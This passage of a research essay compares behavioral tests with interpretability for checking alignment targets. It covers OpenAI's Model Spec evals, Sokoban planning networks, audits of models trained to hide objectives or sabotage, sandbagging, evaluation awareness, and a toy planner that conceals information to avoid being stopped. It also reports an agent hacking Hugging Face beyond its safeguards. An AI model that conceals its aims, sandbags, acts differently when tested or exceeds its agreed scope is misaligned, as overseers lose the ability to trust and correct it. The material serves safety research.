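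Internal evidence can help identify harmful checkpoints that behavioral tests miss, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one checkpoint in ten would do serious harm after release. All the harmless checkpoints pass the behavioral tests, and so do half of the harmful ones, so about 5.3% of the checkpoints that pass are harmful. The developer then examines the models' internals with a method that flags 80% of harmful checkpoints and 5% of harmless ones. Among the checkpoints that passed the behavioral tests, about 47% of those flagged are harmful, compared with only about 1.2% of those not flagged. A developer who rejects all of these flagged checkpoints would discard slightly more harmless ones than harmful ones.

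This calculation assumes that the reading catches harmful checkpoints equally often whether or not they pass the tests. That is optimistic, because researchers usually learn what a reading means by watching behavior, as the OpenAI team did with the toxic persona feature. Friedman and Duede (2026) state this dependence in their title, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Ku and colleagues also stress that finding a pattern of activity does not establish that it causes anything. Someone has to change the pattern and observe the result. A harmful tendency that never showed up while researchers were calibrating the reading could escape both checks.

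### Doubts about the levels themselves

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow used to revere Marr's levels and taught them in summer courses. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) argues that neuroscientists should stop using them as their default framework. He criticizes the enthusiasm for the levels but does not think they are worthless.

Pillow complains that Marr favored the computational level and wanted researchers to start there. Starting there worked for some simple problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could locate a sound by using delay lines to compare when it reaches each ear, long before anyone had experimental evidence of such circuits. This approach worked badly for object recognition, which is hard to describe usefully in advance. Marr's own proposals for vision turned out to be dead ends, and programs that learned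 from large datasets overtook them. Neuroscientists also discovered much about the brain that no analysis of its tasks had led them to expect, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves.

Most alignment targets are more like object recognition than sound localization. Nobody has written down the function from conversations to helpful answers, and Anthropic's first assistant learned from crowd workers' ratings instead. Pillow's criticism is therefore a reason to doubt that a developer can finish her specification before seeing what trained systems do. She still needs at least a partial account of the task to recognize a consistent error, like that of the cash register that multiplies instead of adding.

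Pillow also doubts that the levels separate in brains as they do in digital computers, where a programmer can study a sorting method apart from the machine that runs it. In a neural network, the architecture and learning rule often determine what the network can compute. Ku and colleagues agree that neural networks make the distinction between algorithm and implementation less clear, but they still find Marr's framework useful.

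They describe a similar blurring between the computational and algorithmic levels. Resource-rational analysis asks which thought process would be best for an agent with limited time and computing power. Researchers have used it to work out how many extra tokens a language model should generate before it answers. Suppose a developer wants a medical assistant to keep reasoning for as long as a better answer is worth the delay. Like a computational target, this requirement describes an ideal solution, but the ideal is for the assistant's own process, so assigning it to one level would add little.

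If the levels cannot be cleanly separated, an algorithmic target is much less appealing. The many-to-one maps still exist, because anyone can group networks that compute the same function. But it is hard to find a description between the function and the weights that is both accurate and much shorter than the weights. Without one, a developer cannot state the procedure for one model and reuse it for the next.

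Researchers also disagree about the number of levels. Ku and colleagues mention that the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and John Anderson separated an algorithm from the mental architecture that runs it. Pillow cites a later proposal by Poggio for seven levels and another writer's argument that analog systems have only two. He thinks models of the brain based on recurrent neural networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, could plausibly belong at any of Marr's three levels. He finds it more useful to distinguish descriptive models, which capture patterns in data, from normative ones, which are used to work out what would be optimal.

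This complaint matters less for alignment targets. An alignment target is always normative, and developers can write one without a complete classification of research methods. They need to know what their words refer to and what evidence would count against a system. Angelou (2025) takes a similar, moderate view in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*. She calls the levels a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because any choice of boundaries between them needs an argument. But she still finds the scheme useful and gives typical explanations at each level.

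In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) defends the middle level more firmly. People often call language models pattern-matching engines, and Kelly accepts that this is defensible as a description of the training objective. But he argues that the phrase describes the pressure that produced the system, not the system itself, and that the gap between the two marks a real algorithmic level. That level would give a developer something to write a target about, but it would not show that the model's procedure is simple enough to write down.

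A developer who shares Pillow's doubts can write that a system should be honest, or should have no aims of its own, and leave others to work out whether honesty is a matter of outputs, procedure or circuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents that take roughly this approach.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI describes the behavior it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. The 29 October 2026 version groups the guidance under five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the document its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but some clauses also concern what lies behind the behavior, such as a model's objectives.

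Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, explain how OpenAI measures compliance with its Model Spec. They identified 225 important clauses and, with help from AI models, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. The tested model responds once to each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking then scores the response from 1 to 7 five times, using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The method can test a clause only through what the model writes, because it doesn't examine the model's internals.

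In practice, the clause that the model "must strive to follow all applicable instructions", except those that conflict with a higher authority, is a behavioral requirement. In one test, a developer's message tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The developer outranks the user, so only a single haiku passes. The word "strive" refers to effort, but the test checks only the output, so a model that wrote a single haiku by luck would pass.

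Another group of clauses concerns agents, systems that act as well as produce text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company told agents to stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, like a consultant under contract. They should also minimize irreversible actions and disclose them. This is a computational-level requirement about outcomes, and applying it takes knowledge of the world. For example, deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but a grader who reads only the conversation may not know whether one does. The public tests do not cover agents, and Guo and Wolfe write that OpenAI uses other, internal evaluations to measure such behavior. The October revision let users override the rule on side effects, which the blogger thezvi regrets in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

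In the same September update, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives". An objective is part of what moves a system to act, so this requirement goes beyond outputs, but the heading does not specify what in the network would count as an objective. Two models could produce the same careful accounts for a user, one because she asked and the other because it has concluded that good accounting benefits humanity. They would act differently once she wanted something that the second model thought was bad for humanity, such as legal help for a tobacco company. Testers can therefore check part of the requirement by giving a model instructions that conflict with other aims it might have, but they would miss any aim they hadn't thought of.

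A model can also cause harm without any aim of its own. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA connects the October revision with the scrutiny that followed, and describes the case as an example of how a model can bypass safeguards while pursuing goals that people assigned to it. By that description, the agent broke the rule about staying within an agreed scope, but it may have had no objective beyond the assigned goals.

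OpenAI's list of the sources of risk used to separate misaligned goals from execution errors. According to thezvi, the new version combines them as failures originating with the model. This is reasonable by davidad's standard, because a score over outcomes doesn't distinguish malice from incompetence. But thezvi would keep the distinction, and developers have a practical reason to want it, because greater capability may fix a system's execution errors but could make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous.

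### Clauses about honesty, intent and character

Honesty is the value that depends most on a model's internal state. CNA reports that OpenAI wants its models to be transparent about what they know and do not know. If a model gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a grader with an encyclopedia can mark the answer wrong but cannot tell whether the model was mistaken or lying. Such transparency also rules out claiming ignorance of something the model knows, and the grader cannot detect that with an encyclopedia.

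A tester can still gather evidence by asking the same question in many separate conversations. If the model gives the right year in 95 of 100 neutral conversations but tells one kind of user that nobody knows, it probably has the information and is withholding it. Knowledge in this sense is a pattern across conversations, so a behavioral requirement could cover it by applying to sets of runs. A model that withheld the year from everybody would still pass. Reading its internal representations might reveal the withholding, if someone could establish which representation amounts to knowing the year.

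Faithfulness to human intent also refers to mental states, but those of the people who use the model. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not mean literal obedience, but that a model should try to understand what the company, developers and users want, and use judgment where its understanding is incomplete. In OpenAI's example, somebody who has mentioned preferring predictable hours asks for help comparing job offers. The model may take the preference into account if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

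The example turns a requirement about somebody's mind into one that a grader can check, because the grader can see whether the response states the assumption. It also includes the reason for the requirement, which a list of inputs and outputs would leave out. The person might have changed her mind about hours, and stating the assumption lets her say so. This is the most complete computational-level wording among these clauses. Infobae also reports that the October version includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. That guidance has the same purpose as the stopping requirement, and a developer testing it would have to decide whether it covers how a model plans or only what the model does.

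In thezvi's comparison, the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. The October revision may have widened this difference. A virtue is a lasting disposition to act well for good reasons, so describing one covers what a person would do in many situations and why, without specifying their psychology. Requiring a model to have good character likewise covers more than its outputs without specifying a mechanism.

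The two documents can differ on whether a word refers to motives or manners. OpenAI removed a section called "Love humanity" along with most of its detailed guidance on style. thezvi objects that loving humanity is not a style. If the phrase means a warm tone, a grader can look for it in the text, but a warm tone is poor evidence that a model cares what happens to people. OpenAI has said that it is exploring training methods to help its models internalize its principles, and that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. A model that had internalized the principles could get the same compliance score as one that had only learned to satisfy the grader.

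### Whether an open target can have a test

A critic can reply that a target with no stated level also has no stated test. Suppose a developer promises an honest model and three examiners check it. One compares its answers with the facts, another looks for contradictions between conversations, and a third compares its answers with its internal representations. The model could pass two of these checks and fail the other. Unless the developer said beforehand which check matters, she can cite only the checks the model passed.

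OpenAI has a test, but the wording of the clauses doesn't determine it. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that adding rubrics made the grading more accurate in practice. People reviewed each rubric and compared the grades it produced with human judgments of sample responses. The rubric therefore determines what a clause means in a given case. Writing one is easy for the haiku, but for a clause about objectives or honesty, the writer has to decide which outputs reveal a bad objective or a lie, and so makes a decision about level that the clause left open.

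The 596 conversations also give each of the 225 clauses only two to three tests on average. Even if the conversations were a random sample, three passes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. Guo and Wolfe call the results a "low-resolution view" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores do not weight the clauses by importance. The conversations are ordinary, without attempts to trick the model or make it misbehave. The grader is also the model with the highest score, so if it misreads a clause, it may pass its own responses that make the same mistake. Human checks on the rubrics reduce this risk. The scores date from March 2026, before OpenAI's revisions of August and October.

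Defenders of open wording can point to the law. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but no statute specifies what an intention is in the brain. Courts infer it from documents, testimony and conduct, and the definition of fraud could stay the same if a better kind of evidence appeared. Similarly, OpenAI could apply one document to six models with different weights, some of which reason at length before answering. A requirement on a direction in GPT-4o would have needed new measurements for each of the other models.

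Fraud trials work, though, because courts also have rules about which evidence to admit, who has to prove the case and how strong the proof must be. A clause about motives needs comparable rules. A developer could state that contradictory answers across conversations violate the honesty clause, and that a suspicious internal reading requires an investigation before release. The developer would also have to decide in advance what to do if the investigation found nothing and the reading stayed the same.

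## Whether behavioral tests settle what a system will do elsewhere

A developer may find nothing wrong in behavioral tests but still get a suspicious reading from inside the network. How she should respond depends on how well such readings predict behavior in untested situations, which experiments can measure.

Experiments cannot settle whether a system's internals matter in themselves. A hospital might object to an insincere chatbot even if it always gave the same answers as a sincere one. That is a preference about what kind of system to use, and no finding about how well internals predict behavior could refute it. Most people who argue for examining internals make a different claim, that internals are evidence of how a system will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Hubinger and Shimi both rely on this claim, although they disagree about what the alignment target should mention.

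Testing the claim about evidence requires a comparison, because researchers who have studied a network's internals might have predicted its behavior just as well by watching it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores interpretability tools by having one AI agent predict a model's behavior with a tool and another predict it without the tool. The tool's score is the difference in how well the two agents predict.

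Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input they can construct. Studying its internals can therefore add to behavioral testing only for inputs the tester would not think of or cannot construct, and for inputs on which the model behaves differently because it detects a test.

### A network that plans its moves

The most detailed evidence about a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board and without being programmed to plan. It solves 4.7% more levels when given six extra steps to compute before its first move. This suggests planning, but a collection of good habits could also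 explain it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Probes given the activations did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes usually joined into routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had more time.

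They then tried to change the network's plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, 200 testing the player's route and 200 testing a box's. The network normally takes the short route. Using the patterns the probes had learned, they edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. The network then solved the puzzle by the player's long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and by the box's long route in 56% to 81%. Edits using random patterns of similar size produced the long route in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

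Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers the score. They suspected that the network was gaining time to improve its plan, and the plans they read from its activations improved faster during these circles than at other times. Giving the network six free steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, as their explanation predicts.

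Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's procedure. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in the channel's direction. Erasing the contents of these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The network's weights extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes it. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

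The network's channels don't track route length, although the training penalty of 0.1 points per step would lead one to expect the network to rate long routes lower than short ones. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. "Prefer short routes" and "take the first route that connects" give the same moves on most ordinary levels, so a tester who saw only those levels could easily have chosen the wrong description.

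The results on larger boards are less impressive as predictions. The network's output stage accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so the 2024 study replaced it with probes. The adapted network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels of the original size or smaller. It solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however much time it had. The researchers found that limit by running the network. In the later study, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They evidently understood the mechanism well enough to improve it, but they were then predicting the behavior of an altered network.

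Neither study reports how well a rival team would have done with behavior alone. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. But the later paper presents the same kind of network as an example of a learned planner whose internal values differ harmlessly from its training reward. In the accompanying slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the research aims to reliably tell whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is, and they claim to have identified the plans and "sort of a value function". Evidently, a description can be good enough to predict and steer a network before researchers agree on whether to call the network a planner.

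### Audits for planted objectives

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison when they plant an objective themselves, because they know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it.

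*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Training data is a third kind of evidence, about how the model came to be, so this result does little to show that behavioral tests must be supplemented by examining the network's internals. The three teams could use interpretability tools as well as data and behavioral tests, and the overall result doesn't show what each contributed.

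Sheshadri and colleagues designed a contest that does separate them. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation and quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained an openly available model with 70 billion weights to show each behavior, using four training methods, and trained all 56 resulting models not to admit it. An AI agent replaced the human teams, so the researchers could repeat the contest as often as they liked. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most setups it had one extra tool. It then had ten guesses at the hidden behavior. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 setups.

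With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. With the three best tools, it succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of attempts. Each of these tools had a second model write many varied prompts and collect the answers, without looking inside the model being audited. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the most effective training against confession, the agent's success rate with these tools was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with chat alone. One of them, which added a direction meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3% overall. The model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

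Results for individual behaviors explain the averages. With one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent exposed the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a feature dictionary, which pointed it to features about AI governance, and in 15 with two of the prompt-writing tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that used activations helped the agent notice. A tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation helped because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

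These results are evidence against the idea that internals routinely reveal what tests miss, but they depend partly on the investigator. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the dictionary turned up features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have used that clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect planted behaviors to be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, because brief, narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a network. This should have helped the tools that look inside.

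A more serious limit for this question is that the benchmark includes only behaviors that testers can reach, because the researchers confirmed each model's behavior by writing scenarios that brought it out. The argument for internals is mainly about behaviors that such scenarios would miss. *Would this change your answer?* raises a related doubt about whether tools that help with planted behaviors help equally with natural ones.

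Other audits have succeeded without examining the model's internals. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. The automated agent ran with the same settings as in a real audit, which produces about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. After two hours with the agent's reports, a human auditor classified all five models correctly and gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

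The agent by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed ordinary misbehavior. Better analysis of behavior would therefore have helped, even without access to activations.

The saboteurs were easier to catch because they did not try to hide and because some of them also sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic. An audit of this size could have missed rarer misbehavior. A model that sabotaged one conversation in a thousand would have about a 12% chance of getting through 2,100 conversations without sabotaging any. Treutlein and colleagues leave models that conceal their aims, and models that notice an audit, to future work.

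Every method appears less reliable when models conceal their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which auditors tried to identify models that hid their abilities during evaluations. The auditors classified one of five models correctly using behavior and internal probes, and two of five once they could also train the models.

### Models that recognize a test

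The 3/*n* rule assumes that a system responds to a test as it would to the same situation in use. Evaluation awareness, in which a model infers that it is being tested and responds differently as a result, threatens this assumption. Researchers often use the term for the inference alone, but a model that recognizes a test and behaves as usual does not violate the assumption.

Developers have reported evaluation awareness in their own models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite publications by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and note that the International AI Safety Report for 2026 lists the phenomenon among the past year's key developments. They also describe a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the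 evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator could see this problem in the model's text, without examining its internals.

A model may also represent that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in six openly available models. They computed a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of every model, this direction ranked a random benchmark question and a random real conversation in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

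The probe's signal is modest. It comes from the most favorable layer, and at several others the probe did worse than guessing. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in style and subject, so the probe may respond partly to those differences. A control with random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way, but it cannot rule out this explanation.

The models rarely said anything about being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and had another model score each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting its behavior to the test). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers scored 0. Across prompts, the correlation between these scores and the internal signal never exceeded 0.19 at any layer of any model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation with random directions.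 Testers who rely on what models write would therefore worry about different prompts than testers who rely on the probe.

The direction nevertheless has some causal influence. Heidari and colleagues added it to the activations of four models as they answered, pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side. The average score for how much the models talked about tests rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. The experiment did not measure whether the models behaved better or worse when they represented themselves as being in a test, which a developer would need to know.

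Hua and colleagues' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), the source of Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs, comes closer to that. It changed the activations of a model that behaves differently when tested, so that the model would act during tests as it does in ordinary use. If the method works on models that acquired this trait naturally, developers could repair behavioral tests by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. They would still judge the model by what it does.

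*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes a stricter policy. It argues that a clean test record is no longer strong evidence once models can recognize tests, and that auditors should train probes on the activations that drive a model's decisions. If a probe can persistently tell tests from real use there, the proposal treats this as a warning regardless of behavior. The findings of Heidari and colleagues suggest a difficulty, because every model they studied distinguished the two to some degree, and a warning that applies to every model cannot help a developer choose between them. In the two families of checkpoints they followed, the distinction was already present before any training as an assistant. The proposal depends on identifying the activations that govern decisions, which requires an experiment on behavior.

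### Measuring goals from either side

Many of these studies are meant to identify a system's goal, since knowing it would let researchers predict the system's behavior in many new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively from either behavior or internals.

The behavioral measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives a system a high score for a goal if assuming that it optimizes for that goal predicts its choices well. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that may or may not want cheese, placed in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting some, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. The measure gives zero in this case, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to the maze rather than the mouse. Likewise, a test of an AI system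 provides no evidence on whether it has a goal if that goal could make no difference to the best action.

It is also hard to know how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and each goal predicts different behavior in some situations. More tests rule out some descriptions, but others always remain. Other agents add a further difficulty. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

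Examining a system's internals avoids some of these problems but creates others. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A system's goal may also depend partly on its environment. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow will find the cheese if only the cheese is yellow, even though nothing inside the mouse refers to cheese.

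To support their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used another classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This experiment is too weak to support their conclusion that goals are not directly encoded in a network. A network's weights determine everything it does, so any difference in behavior between the two groups must reflect a difference in their weights that the classifier failed to detect. The Sokoban researchers succeeded by a much more laborious method, tracing how the parts of particular networks work together.

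The Sokoban network also partly answers how finely to describe a goal. Its ordinary behavior fits both "prefer short routes" and "take the first route that connects", and its internals favor the second. But the published description does not determine whether the network "wants" to solve the level or only to connect boxes to targets, and for a system this simple there may be no fact that decides between the two.

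Rajcic and Søgaard recommend realistic simulations, where researchers can watch a system's behavior develop without first deciding what the goals are. They admit that a simulation has to model people and uses that keep changing. A system might also recognize the simulation and behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which is the problem of evaluation awareness.

### What would change each side's mind

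Defenders of testing should change their minds if access to internals repeatedly led to better predictions in a fair comparison, on models that nobody had tampered with. Two teams would get the same model, time and budget, but only one would have the weights. Both would write down predictions of the model's behavior in situations that neither had run, chosen by a third party. If the team with the weights was more accurate, and especially if it predicted harm that the other team missed, that would show that knowing a model's procedure is useful evidence. The Sokoban studies come closest to this test, but they had no second team, and a network with about a million weights is far easier to analyze than a language model.

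Those who recommend examining a system's internals should lower their expectations if their tools keep doing worse than behavioral tests, even when skilled investigators use them. So far the tools have mostly done worse on planted behaviors. AuditBench cannot show how they would do on behaviors that testers cannot elicit, so a fair comparison would have to include some. Researchers could train a model to show a behavior only in a situation that the auditors cannot produce, then ask them to predict what the model would do there.

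An informative experiment on evaluation awareness would compare a model's behavior in ordinary tests, its behavior in the same tests with its representation of being tested suppressed, and its recorded behavior after release. If suppression made the test results worse and behavior after release matched those worse results, the ordinary tests would have misled the developer, and changing the model's internals would have corrected them. If all three agreed, the model's ability to recognize tests would have made no practical difference. Suppressing the representation by steering can itself damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes produced empty answers, so the experiment would also need a control that pushes the activations equally hard in an unrelated direction. Only developers have both the weights of their leading models and the records of how people use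 them, so only they can run this experiment on those models or give outsiders the means to do it.

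## How a requirement on a network's procedure would be checked

A developer who states a target as a procedure has to show that the network follows the steps she wrote down. She must change the part of the network that supposedly holds a variable and see whether the output changes as her procedure predicts. Accurately predicting the network's behavior is not enough, and neither is finding the right information inside it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which a probe can read off information that has no effect on the output.

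It is unclear whether anyone can do this on a large model. Changing a part takes only about two runs of the network per trial, but finding the right part is much harder.

### Matching network parts to variables

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model with a huge number of variables, and the developer's procedure is one with only a few. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers this theory as a way to test claims at Marr's algorithmic level, so that researchers don't give plausible explanations unconnected to what the network does.

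The developer first needs a map from network parts to the procedure's variables. For each variable *X*, she picks a set of network parts, Π<sub>*X*</sub>, and a rule, π<sub>*X*</sub>, that translates the activity of those parts into a value of *X*. The sets must not overlap, and she may leave some parts out. Researchers call such a map an alignment, a different meaning of the word from the one in "AI alignment".

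*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives four inputs, two pairs, and has to determine whether both pairs match or neither does. One neuron computes max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and another computes max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). If the first two inputs are equal, both neurons are zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The map assigns these two neurons to the variable "the first two are the same", and the translation rule is "yes if the neurons' values are equal, no if they differ".

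Together, the translation rules give a function τ that turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the procedure. They also give a function ω that turns a change to the network's parts into the corresponding change to the procedure. Let *L* be the network, *H* the procedure, and *L*<sub>*i*</sub> the network after an intervention *i*. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if

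τ(run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that ω can translate. The developer can intervene in the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention and run the procedure. Both have to give the same values.

Trained networks rarely store a variable in neurons of its own. Suppose one neuron holds 0.8*a* − 0.6*b* and another holds 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. Changing either neuron alone disturbs both *a* and *b*. But 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second is exactly *a*, so an examiner who works with this combination can change *a* without changing *b*. She has rotated the axes she uses to describe the activity. When researchers trained a network on the same matching task, they found no set of neurons that fitted the obvious procedure, but they did find a fit after a rotation. A method called distributed alignment search learns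 the rotation by gradient descent.

The translation between the procedure and the network's internal states has to stay simple. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others that, if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that solves a task counts as running any procedure for that task.

### Swapping a sum between two runs

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while giving some internal part the value it had on another input, the source. The examiner makes the same swap in the procedure and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree. For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

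accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*L*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)],

where *L*(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on *b* after the swap from *s*, translated into the procedure's terms, and *H*(*b*, *s*) is the procedure's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket counts as 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the formula measures only whether the network and the procedure give the same answers.

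The 2021 paper explains the method with a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. Procedure A adds *a* and *b* and then adds *c*. Procedure B adds *b* and *c* and then adds *a*. Both give the same answer for every input, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart.

Suppose the examiner thinks one location in the network holds the intermediate sum. She runs the network on the base (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activity at that location with the activity recorded there when the network ran on the source (4, 5, 7). If the network follows A, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it follows B, the location holds 5 + 7 = 12, and the network should answer 12 + 1 = 13. An answer of 6 would suggest that the location plays no part in the sum.

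The examiner has to choose her inputs with some care, because A and B sometimes predict the same output. In the pair the paper uses to introduce the swap, the source is (4, 5, 6), so A predicts 4 + 5 + 3 and B predicts 5 + 6 + 1, and both are 12. The predictions match whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount between base and source. For random digits this happens 6.7% of the time, so a network that followed B perfectly would still score about 0.067 as an implementation of A.

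If 940 of 1,000 swaps match A, the accuracy is 0.94. Strict causal abstraction requires all of them to match, so A is at best an approximate description, and how good it is depends on which 60 swaps failed. The failures might be scattered at random, or they might all be cases in which the source's *a* and *b* add up to 16 or more, which is true of 6% of pairs of digits. In the second case, the network does something else with large sums, and the claim that it follows A is false in exactly those cases. Like a failure rate from behavioral tests, the accuracy applies to the distribution from which the examiner drew her inputs.

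With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so she can have a computer test every pair instead of sampling. She would also have to check the location that holds the third digit. If every swap at both locations matches, she has proved that A is a causal abstraction of the network. No one can do this for prompts to a language model, so the accuracy there is always an estimate.

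### Swapping the predicted stop request

At the algorithmic level, the stop requirement is that the ranking of plans gives no credit for changing whether the stop request comes. In the toy planner, the honest plan was worth 10 if the system continued and 0 if it stopped. With the predicted probability of a stop, *p*, at 0.5, the honest plan scored 5 and ranked below the concealing plan, which scored 9.

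To check the requirement, an examiner can look for a source situation in which the system predicts that its report would not lead to a stop, so that *p* for the honest plan is 0. She then runs the planner on the original situation, but replaces the honest plan's *p* with this value. A planner that gives credit for avoiding the request now scores the honest plan at 10 and chooses it over concealment. A planner that meets the requirement by treating *p* as 0.5 for every plan chooses the honest plan both before and after the swap. The examiner repeats this with many swaps and counts how often the network chooses the plan that an indifferent planner would choose.

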